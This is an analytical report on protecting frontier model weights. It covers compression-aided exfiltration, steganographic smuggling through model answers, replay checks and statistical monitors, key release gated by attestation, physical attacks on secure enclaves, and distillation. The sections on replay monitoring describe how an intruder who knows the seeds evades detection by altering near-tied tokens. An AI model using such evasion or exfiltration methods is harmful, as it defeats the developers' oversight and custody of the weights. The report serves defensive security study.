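Chips are harder to divide up. The draft requires them to accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, so the manufacturer, or a government that can compel it, could sign firmware that disables the protections. Testing a sample of chips shows whether the promised features work but is unlikely to reveal a back door hidden during manufacture. Members without a chip industry would have to trust the member that has one, or buy from several makers and accept that each could expose the copies on its own hardware.

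## Two experiments on smuggling weights out through a model's answers

A model that serves the public has to send out answers, so it cannot sit behind a cap as tight as the SL5 draft's. An intruder who controls the serving machine could hide pieces of the weights in those answers, and accomplices posing as customers could collect them and rebuild the file. Hiding a message inside ordinary-looking content is called steganography. Two recent studies bear on how well it would work for a file as large as a frontier model. One measured how far a thief could shrink the weights before sending them. The other tested a way to catch altered answers by running the model again and comparing the answers.

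In both studies, the intruder can already read the unencrypted weights but has nobody in the building to carry out a drive. The defender inspects outgoing traffic, so only normal replies get through. Neither team smuggled out a whole model. Both worked with small open models, whose weights anyone can download, and calculated what their results would mean for a larger one.

### How small a thief can make the weights

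Developers routinely compress models to run them more cheaply, storing each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. Their compressed models have to work straight away, but a thief can accept more damage and repair it later. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed two models much further than usual, then trained them briefly to recover what they had lost. Repairing the smaller model took a billion tokens of text, about 0.01 per cent of its original training data.

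The models were Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, with roughly 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights. The scores below come from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing scores about 25 per cent.

| Model | Bits per weight | Times smaller | MMLU score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 1 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 7.9 | 55.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 13.9 | 54.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 27.6 | 48.4 |
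| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 1 | 70.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5.3 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7.1 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.52 | 10.5 | 48.5 |

The best result came from the smaller model, which lost only 1.6 points on the exam at 1.15 bits per weight. Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, though 16 divided by 1.15 is closer to 14. A model with random weights scored no better than guessing after the same repair training, so the surviving ability came from the stolen weights. The exam score makes the result look somewhat better than it is. On ordinary web text, the probability the repaired model gave to the correct next token fell by about a third.

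The larger model did much worse. At 1.52 bits per weight, it scored below the uncompressed 1.5-billion-weight model, so a thief might have done better to steal the smaller one. It got only 50 million tokens of repair, a twentieth as much as the smaller model, so it is unclear whether it was harder to compress or just needed more repair.

The paper's most alarming figure is 160-fold compression, for Meta's Llama-3-70B. The team inferred it from reconstruction error, which measures how far the compressed weights are from the originals. The error stayed low even at 0.1 bits per weight, but a small average error does not guarantee that the model still works, and the team lacked the resources to fully evaluate the compressed model. Large models may compress better, since reconstruction error also fell with size in Pythia, another family of open models. Still, the experiments support only about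 14-fold compression of one small model, and the 100-fold figure for larger models is a guess.

The experiments are also fairly old, and compression methods may have improved since then. *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, an earlier workshop paper by Brown and Mazeika, already claimed up to 16-fold compression. But a developer that stores its weights in 4 bits has already done some of the compression a thief would need, and going from 4 bits to 1.15 shrinks the file only by a further factor of about 3.5.

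### How long the theft would take

Brown and colleagues turn size into time with a simple formula:

*T* = (*M* × *c*) / (*E* × *N* × *s*)

*T* is the number of days and *M* is the model's original size in bits. *c* is the compressed size divided by the original size, so 16-fold compression means *c* = 1/16. *E* is the number of bits the service sends to each account per day, *N* is the number of accounts the thief controls, and *s* is the share of those bits that can carry hidden data. If the defender has a fixed chance *p* of noticing the theft each day, the thief's chance of finishing unnoticed is (1 − *p*)ᵀ.

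Take a model with 1 trillion 16-bit weights, which is a two-terabyte file. Suppose the thief has 10,000 accounts, each of which receives 240,000 bits of text a day (about ten pages), and can use a tenth of those bits. With a 0.1 per cent daily chance of detection, the formula gives:

| Compression | Data to send | Days | Chance of escaping detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 terabytes | about 66,700 (183 years) | practically zero |
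| 16-fold | 125 gigabytes | about 4,170 (11 years) | 1.5 per cent |
| 100-fold | 20 gigabytes | 667 | 51 per cent |

The last column depends heavily on the 0.1 per cent, which Brown and colleagues assumed rather than measured. At 1 per cent a day, the thief with 100-fold compression would have about one chance in 800. The formula also keeps the daily risk constant however many accounts the thief uses, though more accounts would presumably attract more attention. It also leaves out the computation needed to compress the weights on the victim's own servers, which could give the intruder away.

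The kind of output matters even more than compression. In the paper's main scenario, the model has 1.8 trillion weights and the thief controls 200,000 accounts, or 0.2 per cent of 100 million daily users. The team assumed 32-fold compression, slightly beyond the strongest level in its full tests. Putting its figures into the formula gives these times:

| What each account receives per day | Without compression | With 32-fold compression |
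|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, an image and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The defender can avoid most of this increase by generating pictures, speech and video on separate machines. The guarded model then sends those machines only short text instructions, so the connection to them can have a tight data limit. A consortium could therefore give its hospitals a talking assistant and still keep the weights behind a text-only link.

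### Making stolen weights less useful

Brown and colleagues also tried three changes to the weights. In the first, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B further to make its weights less correlated and therefore harder to compress. This made compression only 3 to 10 per cent harder, which would add a few weeks to a theft that takes a year.

Next, the team changed the weights at regular intervals without changing the model's answers, aiming to prevent pieces stolen on different days from fitting together. They found that an attacker could easily undo the change for a single layer, but that recovering the whole model at once was much harder. They concluded that the method isn't enough on its own.

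Forensic watermarking did best. It can help show where a stolen copy came from, though it doesn't prevent theft. The developer makes tiny changes to a random selection of weights in one layer, and the pattern of changes encodes a 128-bit message, long enough for a date and a location. Someone who knows the pattern can later read the message back from the weights. Adding the mark took a tenth of a second on one GPU, so a developer could mark every copy differently. After the team trained the marked model on a further 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3 per cent of the raw bits were wrong, and an error-correcting code recovered the full message.

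That is a mild test, since the thief in the compression experiment used a billion tokens of repair training, more than 800 times as much. The team did not test the watermark against deliberate removal, and it reports no test of a marked model compressed with its own method. The investigator also has to get hold of the stolen weights, which is easy if the thief publishes them but hard if a foreign agency runs them in its own data centre.

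A consortium could easily put a different mark in each member's copy of the weights, which would help trace a leak to a site and might discourage members from leaking. But two members who compared their copies could see which weights differed and might erase the marks. The member that wrote the marks could also frame another member by leaking a copy with that member's mark. Several members would therefore have to supervise the marking, and a mark alone should not be treated as proof of who leaked a copy.

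### Compression and the bandwidth cap

Compression weakens an outbound bandwidth cap because the thief has fewer bits to send. If the thief can shrink a two-terabyte file 14-fold, the half-megabit-per-second cap in the SL5 example delays the theft by less than four weeks instead of a year. To restore the one-year delay, the defender would have to lower the cap to about 36 kilobits per second, which would leave the whole enclave around 1,100 tokens per second, down from 16,000.

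The defender can also compress the model's answers. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* developed this idea in February 2024. A weaker model, whose theft the developer could tolerate, runs both inside and outside the protected data centre. Since both copies make the same predictions, the strong model only has to send the differences between its answer and those predictions. The post gives the example of a future 100-terabyte model that writes a short book for each of the world's 8 billion people. If each token needed only 0.1 bits, the books would total 10 terabytes, a tenth of the model's size, so a thief who captured everything the service sent would still not have an uncompressed copy of the weights.

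The figure of 0.1 bits per token was optimistic. The post's own experiment got below one bit per token, but 0.1 seemed unlikely without further measures. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, have since losslessly compressed chatbot answers to about a tenth of their size, or roughly one and a half bits per token. At that rate, the 36-kilobit cap would allow about 24,000 tokens per second, more than the original cap did without compression. The main difficulty is that both copies of the weaker model must produce exactly the same numbers, because a tiny rounding difference can make the rest of a message unreadable.

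Rinberg and colleagues also tested a far tighter limit, in which the strong model could answer only yes or no. A weaker model outside asked it ten questions and then revised its own answer. Depending on the subject, the weaker model then solved between 7 and 72 per cent of the problems that it had first got wrong and the strong model had got right. However, on most of the tests it did nearly as well when it answered the questions itself, so the strong model's ten bits often added little.

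These measures are not enough for a very popular service. If a service sends out a terabyte of text a day, tenfold compression might cut that to 50 or 100 gigabytes. A thief who could fill all of that with weights compressed 14-fold would have the two-terabyte model within about three days. The cap suits a model that a few thousand researchers use internally, but the defender of a public service also has to check what the answers contain.

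### Checking answers by replaying them

A language model chooses each token partly at random. The random choices come from a seed, a starting number from which software calculates every later draw. If the defender runs the same model again with the same prompt and seed, it should produce nearly the same answer. A team with members from Harvard University and Anthropic built a check on this principle in November 2025 and has revised its account since. The check works like this:

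1. A server between the users and the model records every prompt and answer, along with the seed and the exact version of the model and its software.
2. A separate checking server picks a random sample of these records, which the intruder must not be able to predict.
3. It runs each prompt and answer through its own trusted copy of the model. Because it already has the full answer, it can process all the tokens at once, which is several times faster than writing the answer was.
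4. At each position it repeats the random draw and finds the token that an honest server should have chosen.
5. If the user received a different token, the checking server estimates whether rounding errors could explain the change. If they could, the token is "safe". If not, it is "suspicious" when it was among the model's top few choices and "dangerous" when it was not.
6. Security staff investigate unusual patterns. A stricter system could hold back a failed answer and generate it again.

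Rounding errors arise because computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order gives a slightly different total. The order depends on the chip and on how many other requests it is handling. The difference usually has no effect on the output, but it can change which token the model picks when two are almost tied. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper by several of the same researchers, reports that more than 98 per cent of tokens still match exactly.

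The team counted how many different tokens the check would accept at each position, rather than simulating a particular thief. If only one token is acceptable, the thief can hide nothing there, and if two are, the thief can hide at most one bit. The total across all positions is an upper limit on what a thief could send unnoticed, whatever the method.

The team tested this on 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations, with answers of up to 500 tokens, using four models with 3 to 30 billion weights. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the thief could use less than 0.5 per cent of the information the tokens could carry in theory. The team says this would slow a theft more than 200-fold, so a two-day theft would take over a year.

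### How much the check slows a thief

The 200-fold figure compares the check with no defence. A token chosen freely from a vocabulary of about 150,000 can carry around 17 bits, but a thief who used all 17 would produce gibberish and be caught at once. The thief in the study by Brown and colleagues hides about five bits in each word, or three to four bits per token. The check cuts that to less than 0.09 bits per token, which is still a large slowdown of about 40-fold.

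Compression shortens the theft here too. If a service sends out a terabyte a day and the thief can use 0.5 per cent of it, the thief gets 5 gigabytes a day and needs 400 days to steal a two-terabyte model. That estimate of "over a year" holds only for uncompressed weights. With 14-fold compression the theft takes 29 days, and with 100-fold compression it takes four. These times assume that the thief controls every answer the service sends and has accomplices who receive them all, so a real theft would be much slower.

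The team gives inconsistent traffic figures. It puts a large service's output at a terabyte of text per day in one place and at "1TB tokens" in another, but a trillion tokens would be about four terabytes of text. It also converts 100 billion words a day, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman reported in February 2024, into 200 gigabytes, but at six bytes per word it would be 600 gigabytes. The ratio of 200 doesn't depend on these figures, but any estimate in days does.

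The team gives the false-positive rate as below 0.01 per cent in one place and about 0.01 per cent in another. Both figures are per token and count only honest tokens that the check wrongly labels dangerous. It may label up to another 0.5 per cent suspicious. Even at 0.01 per cent, about one in twenty honest 500-token answers would contain a token wrongly labelled dangerous, so staff could not treat every such label as a sign of an attack.

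Checking takes little compute because a small random sample is enough. If 1 per cent of answers are altered, a sample of about 460 has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one. The team estimates that a service would need only one GPU for checking for roughly every 200,000 that answer users. This estimate covers the chance of sampling an altered answer, but not the chance that the check fails to recognise it.

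The limit also depends on several assumptions about the rest of the system:

- The checking server runs honest code, and nobody can use it as another way out for the weights.
- The records include every answer that leaves, and the intruder cannot change them.
- The intruder can neither predict nor influence which answers the server checks.
- The intruder cannot choose the seeds.
- No information escapes in other ways, such as through the timing of replies.

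The first of these is demanding, because an intruder who took over the serving machines might reach the checking server by the same route. But the checking server only has to report a pass or a fail, so it can use a very slow connection and be almost completely isolated.

### A second test, with a more patient thief

The original team did not settle how a defender should combine small signs of tampering from many answers. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tried the simplest rule, raising the alarm at the first dangerous token. Keri Warr, of Anthropic, had also worked on the original check.

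On four models, the rule raised an alarm in at least 98 per cent of honest runs of 250 answers. The original error rate of 0.01 per cent would predict roughly this, since 250 answers from Qwen3-30B-A3B came to about 70,000 tokens, enough for about seven errors. The rule also missed every theft by an intruder who didn't know the seeds. This intruder always picked tokens the model ranked highly, so the check classed them as suspicious but never dangerous.

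Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues then built a monitor that collects evidence over time. They first ran honest traffic to see how often an answer contains a mismatch and how close the tied tokens usually are. The monitor's evidence starts at 1, and after each answer the monitor multiplies it by

1 + λ(*A* − *q*)

*A* is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch of a given size and 0 if it doesn't. *q* is a cautious upper estimate of how often honest answers contain one. λ sets how strongly the monitor reacts, and it depends only on earlier answers. With honest traffic, the average multiplier is at most 1, so the evidence does not tend to grow. By Ville's inequality, the evidence has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200, the level that triggers the alarm. Errors in estimating *q* are allowed to add another 0.5 per cent, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 1 per cent, however long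 the monitor runs. This guarantee holds only while prompts, hardware and software stay like those in the honest test. The real monitor averages seven such scores, one for each size of mismatch.

The monitor raised no false alarms in the tests. It caught the intruder who lacked the seeds every time, typically after 6 to 14 answers. An intruder who knew the seeds was harder to catch because they changed a token only when two choices were nearly tied and a rounding error could explain the change. The monitor caught every such run on Qwen3-32B at 0.026 hidden bits per token. On Qwen3-30B-A3B it caught none within 250 answers, even at 0.030 bits per token. Honest mismatches are about three times as common on that model, which makes the intruder's changes harder to detect.

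At 0.03 bits per token, a thief needs about 8,400 tokens to send a 256-bit encryption key, or roughly 30 answers of average length. A thief who controlled all the output of a service that produces a terabyte a day could send a little under a gigabyte a day, so stealing a two-terabyte model with 14-fold compression would take about five months. A monitor that ran for months might detect the theft, but nobody has tested one for that long. Keeping the seeds on a separate machine would help most, since the monitor quickly caught the intruder who didn't have them.

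A simpler measure is to withhold the probabilities of the tokens the model nearly chose. The accomplices in this experiment needed to see those probabilities, and without them the thief would need a slower method. Some services give them to customers, but Anthropic's does not.

### Whether one member could check another

One advantage of replay for a consortium is that one member can run the model while another checks it. Karvonen and colleagues designed their version for customers who don't trust a provider. With 300 tokens of output, it could detect almost perfectly whether the provider had secretly switched to a cheaper 4-bit version of the model. A member could use the same test to confirm that a host was running the agreed model.

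Replay requires the checker to have the weights, the seeds and a trusted way to run the model. Giving every member a copy of the weights so that all could watch for theft would create more copies to steal. Whether replay makes sense therefore depends on who already has the weights.

If member A owns the model and member B hosts it, A can check B without making another copy of the weights. But B would have to show A at least the sampled user prompts and the model's answers. B's hospitals might accept this under strict rules, but its defence ministry almost certainly would not.

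If A is both owner and host, the other members have no weights with which to check its answers. They could put a jointly controlled checking server in A's building, where the weights already are, and let it send out only its verdicts. Members would inspect its software and agree on how it samples answers. They would also need to supply and seal the device that records outgoing answers, since A could otherwise leave some out.

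Even this arrangement would not protect the weights from A, because a host that wants to steal them can copy a drive instead of hiding them in the model's answers. Replay is useful against an outsider who has broken into a member's servers, and all the members, including the host, should want to catch such a thief.

The members would also have to agree on equipment, because different chips round numbers differently. When Karvonen and colleagues mixed results from two generations of Nvidia chips, small changes to the settings of Qwen3-30B-A3B became harder to detect. A checking server in one country might therefore need the same chips and software as the servers it checks in another.

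Cryptography may eventually remove the need for a second copy. With a zero-knowledge proof, a host can show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the numbers it used, which could include the weights. In 2025 this was far too slow to be practical. Karvonen and colleagues cite estimates that proving a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-weight model would take about 18 days, after 23 days of preparation. Proving only a random sample of the model's layers would reduce the work. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), by two researchers at the company TrueOpen, applies this idea to models with up to 70 billion weights. TrueOpen plans to use the method in its own network, so it has a commercial interest in the results. To catch hidden messages, such a proof would also have to cover the random choice of each token, because an intruder can run the model correctly and still tamper with that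 last step.

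## The Weight Custody Manifest: keys released only to approved hardware

A host can copy the drive that holds a model's weights, and checking the model's answers doesn't prevent this. Encrypting the weights helps only if the host can't get the key, but the host's machines need the key to run the model. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, released a draft standard for this problem called the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM). Under WCM, a machine gets the key only after proving that it has approved chips and runs approved software. However, researchers have shown that someone with physical access to a server can forge this proof using less than $1,000 of equipment.

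### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing is meant to protect weights while a model is running, when ordinary encryption no longer helps. The processor sets aside part of memory and blocks all other software from reading it, including the operating system and the host's management tools. In many designs, it also encrypts everything it writes there, so the data can be read only inside the processor. Current versions from Intel and AMD can protect a whole virtual machine, which is a software computer running on part of a physical one.

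Large models run mostly on GPUs, so the protection has to cover those too. Nvidia's recent chips encrypt data travelling between the processor and the GPU, and they block unauthorised programs from reading the GPU's memory, but the weights in that memory are unencrypted. According to *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), encrypting them would slow the chip too much, because it rereads the weights for every step of an answer. The paper puts the delay from confidential computing at roughly 10 to 20 per cent even without memory encryption, and reports that most models still run without confidential computing.

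Companies have mainly used the technology to protect customers' data. In September 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere announced that neither it nor the cloud provider would be able to see what customers send to its Model Vault service (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). OPAQUE wants to use the same hardware to protect AI models. "WCM protects the model from the customer," said Imran Siddique, its chief platform officer (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

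### How a chip proves what it is running

Remote attestation is meant to let an owner in another country check whether a host has switched the protection on. The chipmaker builds a secret into each processor, and the processor derives a signing key from it. When protected software starts, the processor computes a measurement, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. It then signs a report containing the measurement and the state of its own security updates.

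The owner first checks the maker's certificate, which shows that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip. The owner then checks the signature and compares the measurement with the expected value. If the host has added a line of code to copy the weights, the measurement will be different.

Attestation identifies the software but does not show that it is safe. If the approved program has a function that exports the weights, the fingerprint will still match and the function will work, so someone has to read the code before approving it.

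Attestation is useful for handing out keys because the key that encrypts protected memory is temporary. According to Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, machines in a data centre start and stop all the time, so each needs a safe way to obtain any lasting secret again when it restarts. For a model, that secret is the key to the weight file.

### One launch, step by step

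WCM adds a signed file, the manifest, that accompanies the encrypted weights. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Siddique writes that the manifest identifies the weights, lists the approved measurements and specifies the evidence the chips must provide. The builder, who made the model, and the custodian, who runs the key broker (the service that releases the key), both sign it.

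Suppose member A built the model and also acts as custodian, while member B hosts it. A launch at B's site would go like this:

1. B's server starts the serving software in its protected memory and asks A's broker for a challenge, a value that works only once.
2. The processor signs a report that contains the challenge, the measurement of the software and a new public key made for this launch. The matching private key stays in protected memory. If the manifest requires it, the GPU provides signed evidence as well.
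3. The broker checks that the manifest is the one it already has on record. Otherwise B could write a more generous policy and sign it itself.
4. The broker checks that the chips' certificates lead back to their makers, that the signatures are valid, that nobody has revoked them and that the challenge is fresh. It also looks for the measurement on the approved list.
5. If everything passes, the broker encrypts the model's key so that only the private key from step 2 can open it. If anything fails, it sends no key.

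The challenge stops B from sending an old report from a machine that has since changed. Sealing the key to one launch stops B from forwarding a genuine report from an approved server to collect the key on another machine.

This is close to the division of roles that Nvidia recommends. It also gives A a say over further copies, because a second copy is unreadable until A's broker releases a key for it. A would not have that say under the SL5 draft.

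### What withdrawing access can undo

The broker's permission expires unless the serving software renews it at set intervals. If renewal fails, the software must stop answering requests and wipe the key. A can therefore withdraw access without B's help by refusing the next renewal. Google's connected Gemini servers work in a similar way, with a limit of 30 minutes.

Refusing renewal reliably prevents new launches, but stopping a model that is already running is less certain because it depends on the software in B's building. That software needs a trustworthy clock, since a host that could slow the clock could delay the deadline. It also has to erase the key properly, and Siddique warns that a program can record the key as wiped without clearing it from memory.

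The broker cannot recall weights that B has already copied out in readable form. Withdrawal also fails if B has obtained the key itself, because B still has the encrypted file that the key opens. A could encrypt its next model under a new key, but that would not protect the old model. Withdrawal suits a partner that leaves the consortium peacefully or a site that fails an inspection, but it comes too late against a partner that has already decided to steal.

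### What OPAQUE has tested

The standard is still a developer preview. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange with the broker on an Nvidia H100 GPU, and on separate AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. OPAQUE reported these results itself, and it sells the kind of product that would use the standard.

Outsiders can run a public demonstration, which tests much less. According to Pogorelec, the broker and the protected software are both parts of one ordinary program. The chips' evidence is made up, and the key is a placeholder. Siddique ran a version of the demonstration for his article. The broker correctly released the key for the approved measurement and refused it for a changed one, but the test involved no weights or protected hardware.

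OPAQUE also publishes a suite of 91 checks, all of which its reference software passes. They cover the manifest's signatures, the decision to release a key, how the key is handled afterwards, and the records for models derived from the original. The certificates in these checks are artificial too, and none of the checks verifies a GPU's signature. Siddique calls the result a self-test, not independent certification.

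Passing the suite is good evidence that the broker's logic follows the rules. A consortium would still have to test the whole chain, including the GPU, the clock and key erasure, on the machines it planned to use. It would also want a second team to write its own version of the broker, since a mistake in the reference software could otherwise reach every site.

### Physical attacks on protected chips

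More seriously, the broker cannot recognise a stolen signing key. If an attacker has extracted the key from a genuine processor, any report signed with it looks valid. OPAQUE acknowledges this and refers readers to the published attacks.

The most important of these is TEE.fail, which researchers disclosed in October 2025. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) placed a small device between a server's memory module and its slot and recorded the encrypted traffic. They built the set-up for less than $1,000 from second-hand parts, with tweezers and a soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000.

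In current server chips, the same data at the same memory address always produces the same encrypted value, so an observer can learn to recognise certain values and work out a secret from the pattern without breaking the encryption. The researchers extracted the key used to authenticate attestation reports from an Intel server with all its security updates. They could then sign reports for software that had no protection. They also took signing keys from a protected virtual machine on a recent AMD processor.

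The attack affected Nvidia's GPUs indirectly. The researchers presented another computer's GPU attestation as their own, so they passed Nvidia's check while running AI programs without protection.

The attacker also has to control the server's operating system, which is an obstacle for a burglar, but a host already controls it. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack, though expert researchers took far longer to work out how to do it.

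Another attack from 2025, Battering RAM, uses a device in the same position. The device makes two memory addresses lead to the same physical location, so the attacker can reach protected data through the wrong address. Both attacks exploit the predictable encryption, according to *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026). An older Intel design for personal computers varied the encryption at every write and resisted attacks of this kind, but it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, while the server version can protect a terabyte.

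Neither Intel nor AMD plans a quick fix. Intel has indicated that a software update cannot change how its current processors encrypt memory. AMD plans no mitigation, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), because physical attacks are outside what the product is designed to stop. Both companies expect customers to use a host they trust. That is reasonable for a bank renting servers from a large cloud company, but WCM is meant for cases where the owner does not fully trust the host.

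Some attacks need only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes one that extracted a root secret from AMD's older Milan server processors, which derive their attestation keys from that secret. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that recovered model weights directly by watching encrypted memory.

Member B owns the server and employs the people who enter the room, so it could extract a signing key and forge a report for the approved software containing its own public key. The report would pass the broker's checks, and the broker would send B the key to the weights. Requiring GPU evidence might not help, since B has genuine GPUs that can answer the challenge. Nobody seems to have demonstrated this attack against WCM, but each step follows from what Chuang and colleagues did.

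RAND estimated in 2024 that a capable intelligence agency had a 20 to 40 per cent chance of breaking such protections. That now looks too low for a state that hosts servers of the types attacked since then. The Weight Custody Manifest would still stop a courier who steals a drive, an administrator who copies a file, or a hacker who takes over the host's ordinary software. To steal the weights, the host would have to deliberately tamper with hardware, which inspectors might notice.

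### Approving chips one at a time

One response is to accept only chips on a list, rather than trust every genuine chip. Chuang and colleagues recommend this for chips in physically secure places. In Sakurai's design, TEE Anchor, an organisation issues a certificate for each processor it manages, based on the processor's unique identifier. During attestation, the verifier checks that the identifier in the chip's evidence matches one on the list.

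Checking each chip against a list of approved hardware stops an attacker who extracts a key from a server at home and uses it to pretend the server is in a trusted data centre. The maker's certificate ties the stolen key to the chip it came from, and that chip isn't on the list. The check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel machines. The organisation can also remove a chip from the list immediately, without waiting for the maker to act.

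Intel has proposed a similar scheme for its own processors. AMD has one too, but it seems to be only for cloud companies. TEE Anchor works with several makers' chips, which would suit members that buy from different suppliers. Sakurai works for Acompany, a Japanese company with a confidential computing laboratory, so his comparison with rival schemes is not entirely neutral.

TEE Anchor does not cover attackers with physical access to the listed machines, and B has physical access to all of its own. A list would stop B from using a secret server elsewhere, but not from attacking a listed server in the approved room. The other members would therefore have to guard the room as well as the list.

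Occasional inspections would not be enough, because B could attach the device, take the signing key, remove the device and use the key months later. It could even take the key before the consortium approved the chip. Inspectors from other members would have to take charge of the processors at delivery, reset any keys that an earlier owner might have extracted, and seal the servers before adding them to the list. After that, opening a server would have to set off an alarm immediately. The arrangement would resemble Urenco's closed centrifuges, except that a few minutes with an open case could be enough to compromise the weights.

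### Scrambling the weights in memory

CloakLM, which Jain and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology published in June 2026, deals with a different leak. Serving software normally puts a model's weights into GPU memory in large unbroken blocks and in a predictable order. Someone who obtains a raw copy of the memory can therefore work out where each layer begins and rebuild the model. CloakLM makes this harder in three ways:

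- It loads the layers in random order.
- It scatters each layer over small, separate pages of memory, and can move them again while the model runs.
- It fills the connection between processor and GPU with harmless traffic, which slows down anyone using that connection to copy the memory.

The program running the model works normally because it has a map of the pages, but a thief without the map gets the weights in the wrong order.

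Jain and colleagues tested it on models with 8 to 30 billion weights. It caused no measurable delay in answering, and performance stayed stable when the software moved the pages once every 1,500 steps. Loading took about 1.1 seconds longer per gigabyte. That would add about 37 minutes for a two-terabyte model loaded over one connection, and less if many GPUs loaded at once.

The scrambling worked well against the attacks tested. Those attacks rebuilt up to 11 gigabytes of an unscrambled model from a memory copy in about eight hours, but could not rebuild even 64 megabytes in that time when scrambling was on. The extra traffic helped less, raising the time to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to over eight minutes. At that rate, copying two terabytes would take only about six hours.

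These results have limits. The attack on the memory copy tried different arrangements of the pages until the model gave a known answer. An attacker might work much faster by matching pages using statistical patterns in their numbers. The team also simulated the device that spies on the connection, and tested the defence against it on a small image-type classifier rather than a language model. Jain and colleagues say they aim to make theft harder, and do not promise secrecy.

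For a consortium, CloakLM's larger limit is that it assumes an honest host. Anyone who controls the operating system can read the map. The members could keep the map in memory protected by confidential computing, but TEE.fail can observe that memory. CloakLM would be more useful against another customer in the same data centre, or a technician who can attach a probe but has no access to the software.

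### Who would run this in a consortium

The members first have to settle who runs the broker. If B ran it for its own site, it would protect nothing. If A ran it for everyone, A could cut off any partner at the next renewal, and a government that controlled A could demand the keys. The members could instead divide the model's key so that several of them must cooperate to release it, as one proposal for a joint AGI project suggests.

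The broker would also be a single point of failure. If it went down for longer than the renewal period, every site would stop. With a period of a week, a short outage would do no harm, but a member that had quarrelled with the others could use the model for up to seven more days. A second broker in another country would reduce the risk of an outage, but it would give thieves a second place to steal the keys from.

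The members would also have to agree on who approves software and chips. WCM requires signatures from the builder and the custodian, and in a consortium those two could be the same member or close allies. Each member should be able to read the serving code, compile it and confirm that it produces the fingerprint on the approved list. OPAQUE says that two independent builds of its software tools matched across 5,948 files, so such checks are practical for at least some software. However, every update changes the fingerprint and needs new signatures, so an urgent security fix might be delayed until the slowest government signs.

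The chipmaker is harder to replace. According to Sakurai, the maker knows either the attestation key or the secret behind it. A maker could forge a report without opening a server, and so could a government that can compel the maker. The forger would still need the encrypted weights, but a member that hosts a copy already has them. Requiring evidence from both an AMD processor and an Nvidia GPU would force an attacker to defeat two companies' protections, but both companies are American, as is Intel. Arm, which is British, has designed an alternative, but no production hardware was available, so Sakurai tested it on an emulator.

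If the United States hosted the weights, the other members would rely on American chips to protect them from the American government. If France or Japan hosted them, American chips would be a more useful check on the host, but the host could still physically attack the chips.

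## Copying a model through its answers: the distillation campaigns

Controls on hardware and keys can stop a host from reading a model's weights, but everyone who uses the model still receives its answers. A rival can collect those answers and train another model to imitate them, a practice called distillation. On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of doing this to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Their joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. A consortium that kept all its weights in one guarded building would still face this kind of copying, because its members would want to use the model.

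### What a student model learns

The model being copied is the teacher, and the model that learns from it is the student. The copier sends the teacher many prompts that call for the skills the student should learn, and keeps the good answers. It then trains the student to give a high probability to each token of the teacher's answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Answers that include the teacher's reasoning are especially valuable because the student can learn the steps as well as the result. The teacher can also write practice tasks or grade the student's attempts.

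DeepSeek published some of the clearest measurements of distillation in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), where it copied its own model. It trained smaller open models on about 800,000 examples produced with R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion weights, and reported their scores as percentages.

| Model | Competition maths (AIME 2024) | Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
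| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Student with 32 billion weights | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Model of the same size, trained by trial and error without the teacher | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Student with 7 billion weights | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |

The larger student came within ten points of a teacher about 20 times its size. But DeepSeek had R1's full reasoning, which an outsider usually lacks, and these tests cover only subjects with checkable answers. According to ASIS International, a White House memo of April 2026 said distilled models appear comparable "on select benchmarks".

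The evidence from 2026 is harder to interpret. The US agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot acknowledged "a noticeable gap in user experience" between K3 and both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, as MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reported. K3 also contains Moonshot's own work, so neither its strengths nor this gap shows how much distillation contributed to its performance.

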